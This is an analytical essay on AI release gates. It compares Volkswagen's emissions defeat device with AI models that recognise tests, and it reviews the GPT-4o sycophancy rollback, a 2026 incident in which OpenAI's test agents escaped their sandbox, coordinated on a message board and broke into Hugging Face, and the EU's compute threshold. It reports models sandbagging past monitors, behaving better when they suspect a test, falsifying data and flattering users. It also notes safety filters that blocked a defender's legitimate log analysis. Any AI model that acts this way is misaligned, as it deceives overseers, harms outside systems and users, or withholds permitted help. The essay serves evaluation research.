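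SpaceXAI states in the Grok 4.6 model card that the model scores below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert average, but readers can't check the claim because the June 2026 framework gives no figure to compare that score with.

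## Vehicle emissions tests and AI models that recognise a test

Car makers have had to meet public numerical pass marks for decades, and a car that fails can't go on sale. In the laboratory, a technician drives the car through a published sequence of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main American sequence covers about 11 miles of city driving. Instruments sample the exhaust to measure the weight of each pollutant per mile. For the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2008, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile.

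The emissions test was close to an ideal machine-checkable gate. The regulator fixed the test, the pass mark and the consequence in advance, and any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the measurement. But Volkswagen's engineers also knew exactly how the technician would drive the car during the test.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

The cars had two sets of engine settings, one of which was "intended to run only during certification testing", according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The software recognised the test and turned the emissions controls fully on, then made them less effective in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road, which would be about 2.8 grams per mile.

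Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of them on a state regulator's dynamometer. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments probably did not cause the high readings.

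The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the study that exposed Volkswagen to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers tested the cars in spring 2013 and submitted their report in May 2014. A voluntary recall followed that December, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to using a "defeat device", the legal term for such software, until 3 September 2015. The EPA issued its formal notice on 18 September. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the notice covered about 482,000 cars. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in 2017.

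More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because every run on the dynamometer repeated the conditions that the software recognised. A thousand runs would have produced a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong emissions figure.

### Testing cars on the road

Soon after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The European Union went further and made a road test part of the approval of new cars.

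European regulators had been working on that test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 recent diesel cars, more than 140 hours of driving, and found that the cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. A car can do this without software that recognises a test, because if engineers tune an engine only for the speeds and temperatures of the laboratory, it may perform badly everywhere else.

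In the European road test, a driver takes the car through city, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure the exhaust. Temperature, altitude and traffic vary within stated limits, so engineers know the range of conditions but not the exact sequence. The pass mark is the highest permitted ratio of road emissions to the laboratory limit. For new types of car, the ratio was 2.1 from September 2017 and 1.43 from January 2020. A diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could therefore emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road at first, and about 114 later. Part of the allowance covers the lower precision of portable instruments.

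Diesel cars approved under the road test have emitted much less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than the first cars built to the same laboratory limit. Makers fitted better exhaust treatment, which they had had little reason to run at full strength when only the laboratory result counted. But ICCT (2020) argued that the United States still needed more real-world measurements, partly to check for unidentified defeat devices.

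### Two ways for an AI model to distort a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Sandbagging* is when a model conceals its true capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this could lead developers to release dangerous models with too few safeguards. Sandbagging weakens capability gates, which block a model for scoring high. A model that recognises a behaviour test could instead behave unusually well, so it too could pass a gate that should block it.

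A pass on a behaviour test supports a claim about deployment only if the behaviour carries over from the test to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it takes a task for a test and at rate u when it doesn't. It takes a share t of test tasks for tests, and a share d of real tasks. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

rate in use − rate in test = (t − d) × (u − m)

The gap is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (t = d) or if its suspicions don't change its behaviour (u = m). For Volkswagen's cars, t was close to 1 and d close to 0, and the software made u far larger than m.

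A fixed, public test tends to raise t, because a model can see the questions and discussions of them during training or on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. A score from such a run does not measure the skill the test was designed to measure.

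### How well models tell tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* summarises an experiment from 2025 that asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On transcripts of agents at work, scores reached 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. Such comparisons can mislead if different models wrote the test transcripts and the real ones, a flaw that *EvalDetectBench* identifies and corrects for.

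Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models with downloadable weights, and the probe scored above 0.7 on all of them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal distinction between test and real prompts grew with model size, following a power law. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe detects.

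Developers can't fix the problem by telling a model that it is in deployment. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. The wording of the prompts apparently affected these estimates more than the instruction did.

Recent safety reports give figures for how often models suspect a test. The figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's system card for Astra, which includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from internal measurements.

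| Model | Setting | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high effort | reasoning that mentions a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high effort | same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | same | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | replayed internal coding tasks | same | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |

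The methods differ too much to rank the two companies' models, but rates have risen within each company's series. Anthropic's measure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

Models probably recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that internal measurements indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns (steps of a test conversation), but the model also expressed it in only 0.3% of all turns. A monitor that read only the output would have missed about 95% of the turns in which the internal measurements found awareness.

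### Does recognition change what models do?

Apollo ran a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate is below 0.3%, so the model would pass almost any gate. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised a test and Apollo had only three days. As with the dynamometer tests, more runs would not have stopped the model from recognising the test.

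To learn how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises it. The simplest method is to tell the model about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

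If those rates held generally, a model that recognised half of its tests and none of its real tasks would take shortcuts in 20.5% of tests and 34% of real tasks. It would pass a gate that allowed shortcuts in up to 25% of tests. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative. The sentence also told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was of its behaviour.

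In the reverse experiment, researchers suppress the model's recognition of a test by finding the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test" and subtracting it while the model works. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, doing this to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites similar findings from tests of covert action, where reasoning about a test could reduce such actions and removing that reasoning could increase them.

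Lost recognition may not explain the whole increase, because changing a model's internal activity can also make it behave erratically. Researchers can check for this by subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same strength and comparing the results. Still, even a rise from 0% to 1% would matter for a gate that requires zero failures.

Longterm Wiki reports that training against scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both figures cover the same tests, stated awareness rose by about 2 runs in 100 and covert actions fell by almost 13 in 100, so the rise in stated awareness can't explain most of the improvement, though awareness the model didn't state might.

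In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to produce a marker in tests, so they knew in advance how recognising a test would change its behaviour. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a model in deployment. Changing the model's internal activity worked less well than changing the prompt. A small change in behaviour in the suppression experiments may therefore mean only that the suppression was incomplete.

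### The case against alarm over sandbagging

Most demonstrations of sandbagging start with a model that has an instruction or a reason to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which the system prompt told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. In another, the prompt gave the model a goal in mathematical research and said that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it had to. These experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do so without such a prompt.

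Gates still have to account for deliberate underperformance, because a developer or an intruder could train a model to do it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether experts would notice. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys that performed normally but looked suspicious. A second team could not reliably tell which were which. Training a model on correct answers to the test tasks did bring out hidden ability, sometimes after a single example. But the same training could also improve a model that had been performing normally, so a higher score afterwards did not prove deliberate underperformance.

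That ambiguity hardly matters for a capability gate, which is meant to measure what a determined person could get a model to do. A thief who stole the weights could train the model too, so a developer can include such training in its elicitation and use the higher score, whatever explains the difference. This has become more important now that reading a model's reasoning is less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging.

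Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues that models in some experiments may misbehave because they go along with what the researchers seem to expect. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In such cases, u − m in the formula is negative, which means the test overstates the danger.

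That error is safer for a gate, but a model can also make it outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had said that parts of a real environment were simulated and had then taken actions outside their instructions. A model that behaves worse when it thinks its environment is simulated could do damage if it is mistaken.

### Written by engineers or learned in training

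Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for a second set of engine settings and the company could be punished for installing it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found internal representations that separate tests from deployment "despite not being explicitly trained to make such distinctions". Developers train models on large numbers of graded tasks, and a model that predicts how the grader will judge it can earn a higher grade. OpenAI saw Astra's reasoning about grading and monitoring increase slightly during training.

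The European diesel cars that met the emissions limit in the laboratory but emitted seven times that amount on the road are often a closer comparison for AI models than Volkswagen's American cars. Makers of the European cars optimised for the test, and the cars performed differently outside it even when they had no defeat device. European regulators fixed this by changing the test so that a car had to perform over a range of ordinary conditions, which didn't require them to prove bad intent.

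Intent still matters for blame. A developer that discovers its model recognises a test has not cheated, but it becomes responsible for what it does next. If it keeps citing the same test as evidence of safety without saying how often the model recognised it, the developer misleads the public much as Volkswagen misled its customers.

### Tests built from real work

The nearest equivalent of a road test for an AI model is to replay real conversations. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and checks it for undesirable behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real conversations. In the replays, they stayed within 2.6 times the real rate.

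OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. Among behaviours whose frequency then changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This is direct evidence that behaviour in the replays carried over to real use. But a gate with a numerical pass mark also requires accurate predictions of the size of the change.

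OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. That is a factor of about 13, much larger than the earlier factor of 2.6. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't depend on the tasks where one of them mentioned a test, but this check can't remove cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

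Replays provide the weakest evidence about rare disasters. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, but even if the monitor misses nothing, zero flags in 54,218 independent tasks shows only that the rate is below about one in 18,000, which would still allow 55 cases in a million tasks. Old conversations also can't contain situations that arise only because a new model is more capable.

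Those situations still need handwritten tests, which developers can make more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute compares its tests with its staff's use of a coding agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test both in the laboratory and in real use, the test can still represent that use fairly. Only suspicion caused by the test environment adds to t − d.

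A gate could include this comparison as a condition. The developer would measure awareness on test tasks and on comparable real ones, and declare the test void if the rate on test tasks exceeded the rate on real ones by more than a stated ratio. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) already reports this comparison. Beam voiced awareness about as often in safety tests as in normal use, except in the jailbreak test, where it sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. A developer would want to allow for that exception, since noticing an attack can help a model resist it.

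### Surprise tests and internal measurements

Regulators can choose a car without warning and test it under conditions the maker did not expect. An outside tester could do the same with a released AI model by sending tasks through ordinary customer accounts. The tasks have to look like ordinary work as well as being secret, because a model that has never seen a question may still recognise the style of a test. Disguising a test is harder before release, when every outside user is a tester, although a developer can mix test tasks into its staff's daily use of the model.

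Measuring a model's internals could serve the same purpose as inspecting a car's software, but the results are less conclusive. A probe that scores 0.7 ranks the wrong prompt as more test-like in three pairs out of ten. Most published figures cover only how often models recognise a test. In a post on Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic reports awareness in 43% of audits but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. In the formula's terms, Anthropic has published an estimate of t but not of u − m, and readers need both to tell how far to adjust the test results. Anthropic has the tools to estimate u − m, since its report on Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of test awareness.

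Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, u − m would be zero and recognising a test would do no harm. Consistency is a better long-term goal than keeping models from noticing tests, which becomes harder as they improve. But the developer has to verify it, and a model that behaves consistently in every recognisable test may still behave differently elsewhere. The suppression experiments and the replays are the best available checks for such differences.

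### Measuring behaviour after release

Monitoring in real use measures the rate that the test was supposed to predict. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' work involved tools. OpenAI has also turned observed failures into new tests and reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

A gate could use such data by setting a ratio like the European one. Suppose a developer measures a violation rate of 0.1% before release and commits to stronger safeguards unless it can show that the rate in real use is no more than twice as high. If reviewers then find six violations in a random sample of 6,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound is just under 0.2% and the model passes. A popular model handles that many conversations in moments, so the sample is quick to collect. The reviewers would have to correct for violations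 they miss, as developers do with automated graders, and the developer would have to publish the permitted ratio before seeing the first results.

Such a rule would have exposed Volkswagen's cars as soon as somebody measured the emissions of a few on the road. But the cars had been on sale for about five years before the West Virginia researchers did this, and for seven before the EPA issued its notice. Monitoring an AI model can begin on the first day of deployment, but it detects a failure only after the model has acted, so it suits harms that are frequent and reversible. For irreversible harms, the developer has to rely on the tests it ran before release and on safeguards that would work even if those tests were wrong.

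## Failures outside the gate: GPT-4o in 2025 and the Hugging Face incident in 2026

The emissions test measured the right pollutant under the wrong conditions. In two well-documented failures at OpenAI, no gate covered the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

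### How the GPT-4o update passed its review

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks each candidate update went through before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
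| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not block it |
| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new version, and staff compare ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. It also had tests for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but used them mostly to track progress. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based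 on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

According to the investigation, users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts can both be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but didn't enter it in the test record.

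OpenAI decided the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

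### What users' approval did to the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

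An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* in the total and quality has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.9 − 0.4*w*  
flattering: 0.7 + 0.2*w*

Training favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds one third. If the weight starts at 0.2, a change that adds 0.1 does no visible harm by itself, and neither does a second change of the same size. A team that tests each change separately will therefore approve both, but together they raise the weight to 0.4, which is above the threshold.

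The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to win through the new reward. As with Pollanen's correlated tests, the second check added much less evidence than it seemed to.

### Blocking a launch without a number

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. This is an unusual promise for a company that otherwise attaches numbers to its tests. The April update is a good argument for it, because the only people who noticed the problem had no score to support their concerns.

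One warning that turned out to be right doesn't show how reliable such warnings are, though. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so only about 31% of flagged updates would be bad. Cancelling every flagged update would therefore lose many good ones. Delaying the launch for a closer look would take a few days' work each time, which seems minor compared with releasing a faulty update to hundreds of millions of people.

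OpenAI didn't say whose concern is enough to block a launch, or what lifts the block. A company can set those rules in advance even when it can't set a pass mark. It could let a named team object in writing, then hold the launch until the team withdraws the objection or an executive overrules it and records the reasons. An auditor could check whether an objection was made and what happened to it, though no program could check whether it was right. Such a record would also have shown whether anyone flagged sycophancy in April 2025.

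### The break-out from a test environment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training several research models as agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some started leaving messages for one another in an internal service for installing software, and then found ways to reach the internet through that service.

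An internal team noticed both in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused a service outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't grasp the significance of the messages. Security staff closed the known weak points and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Hacking tests then resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' services. From 10 to 12 July they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some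 private data. Over the following week, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Much of this effort couldn't have raised the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the right string from public code. But some had read that the grader also checks how an agent obtained the string, so they kept going to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check.

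Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and contained the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, but didn't know which model was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which they linked to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), on 21 July, said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate but omits that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert.

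No release gate could have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

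Switching off refusals makes sense in a capability test, but that is no reason to switch off monitoring, because an alarm that pages staff doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It built those monitors after the incident, so the ones it had in July might have done less well.

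Anthropic has had this problem too, not just OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

### Five kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a harm, setting or stage of development that no gate tests. The two failures and what OpenAI did afterwards illustrate each main kind.

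| Gap | Documented example | Why a gate missed it, or could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A harm nobody measured | Sycophancy in the April 2025 update | The review had no test for it |
| A harm that resists measurement | Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | It is rare and develops slowly |
| A stage before the gate | The break-out during testing | The gate applied to release |
| Changes after release | A new personality for GPT-5 | Published scores described the old version |
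| Many systems together | Agents sharing discoveries on a message board | Tests usually score each agent separately |

Emotional dependence was a known concern long before anyone had a test for it. OpenAI employees were arguing about it in 2020, when an AI companion app used the company's technology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still called such problems "particularly challenging to measure", partly because they are serious but appear to be uncommon. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%.

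A small trial can't detect changes in anything so rare. If 10,000 people use the old version and 10,000 use the new one, a rate of 0.07% means about 7 cases in the first group. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 14 in the second. But even if the update had no effect, at least 14 of the 21 cases would fall in the second group by chance about 9% of the time. A large company can recruit more users, but that exposes more people to the harm.

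The change to GPT-5 did no documented harm, but it shows how quickly published results can go out of date. The system card gave sycophancy scores for the model at launch. OpenAI later made the model's personality "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a notice in which the company wrote that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality". OpenAI was right to rerun the test, and it had no sycophancy test in April, but it gave readers only a comparison with the previous version and no new score.

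METR and the research organisation Redwood Research carried out an outside investigation of the agents' cooperation. Greenblatt (2026), who took part, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

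A low success rate is less reassuring when agents can share what they find. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular way out. A test of single agents would show a success rate close to zero. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, and with a message board the others can then use the same way out.

An agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The first agent would have passed a test that ended when it paused. The group's influence had limits, since other agents refused to take part and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

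### Can every failure become a new gate?

A defender of gates could answer that each gap needs only one more test, and OpenAI has written several. One was prompted by the Hugging Face incident and uses ExploitGym's hardest problems. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked a forbidden target and Astra never did. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of test conversations for emotional dependence, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

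The sycophancy test gives the best evidence that such repairs work. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better), a fall of 64%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model might have learned to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic, as Goodhart's law would suggest. But in early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The improvement therefore carried over to ordinary use, unless both measurements share a grading error.

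OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025 and published results from one in August. For emotional dependence, it published a test about five years after the first internal arguments about the problem. The company could foresee the harm in both cases. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users had been foreseen. But nobody had turned the worry into a test that could delay a launch.

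More gates also mean more false alarms. If a company has 20 gates and each wrongly fails 5% of harmless updates, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The company will then have to loosen its pass marks, override failures routinely or release much less often.

Safeguards on deployed models can also block legitimate work. To work out what its attackers had done, Hugging Face needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events full of real attack commands. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI expects its monitoring of Astra to interrupt legitimate work too, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but the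 task stops for customers who use the model through their own software.

Even a company that accepted all these drawbacks would have gates only against failures it had already seen. Such gates can do little against an adaptive system. In early July, staff closed the known weak points and the agents found others within days. OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". The researchers who investigated the incident told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar ones as agents become more capable.

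Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list of past events leaves out. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

If a developer has logged 40 failures, and 10 of them were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 25% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The developer could publish this figure with its list of gates. The figure would probably be too low, because it assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, and each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

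The list also depends on how thoroughly someone investigates. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their researchers spent six days at the company. That period excluded the warning signs of late May and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Outsiders know about both mainly from OpenAI.

### A gate as one layer

The better defence of gates is that nobody should expect them to catch everything. A gate stops the failures that people foresaw and could measure. After a model passes, the developer releases it in stages, monitors it and keeps a way to withdraw it. If a gate misses 20% of serious problems and monitoring misses 20% of those, only 4% of serious problems escape both.

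That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and in both cases they didn't. In 2026, OpenAI underestimated a model and left its tests unmonitored while the product filters were also switched off. In 2025, users' approval shaped the training and also decided the A/B test. A second layer helps most if it uses different evidence from the first and if different people decide when to switch it off.

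A slower staged release would probably have reduced the harm from the GPT-4o update. OpenAI started with a small group but expanded to everyone in about a day. Complaints made the problem obvious within two more days. If the company had first offered the update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users and waited until the following week, about 5 million people would have received it, probably including some of the users who complained loudest. OpenAI now plans to add an "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice flattery that doesn't show up in thumbs-up counts, though they are unlikely to include many of the people most vulnerable to it.

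Rollback depends on having a good earlier version. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so withdrawing it could not have prevented most of those cases. A release plan should therefore name the version to restore, and the developer should run any new test on that version too.

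A model that acts inside a company before release can't be rolled back. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights, but that didn't undo the intrusion. The equivalent of rollback at this stage is the power to stop a run early, and OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can do that and who can approve a restart. One rule could be that if an agent reaches the internet without permission, the run stops until somebody outside the team has explained how it did so. That rule doesn't require anyone to predict what the agents will do next, and it would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

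## Thresholds in law and who can check them

A company can rewrite or ignore its own stopping rule. The European Union and California have now given legal force to some rules on AI models. The EU sets a numerical threshold itself, while California requires the largest developers to follow whatever safety framework they publish.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act contains one of the easiest rules in AI law for a machine to check. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most advanced models that could spread widely through society.

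A developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's text of *Article 52*. The Commission has to publish a list of these models.

Developers usually estimate training compute as

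operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

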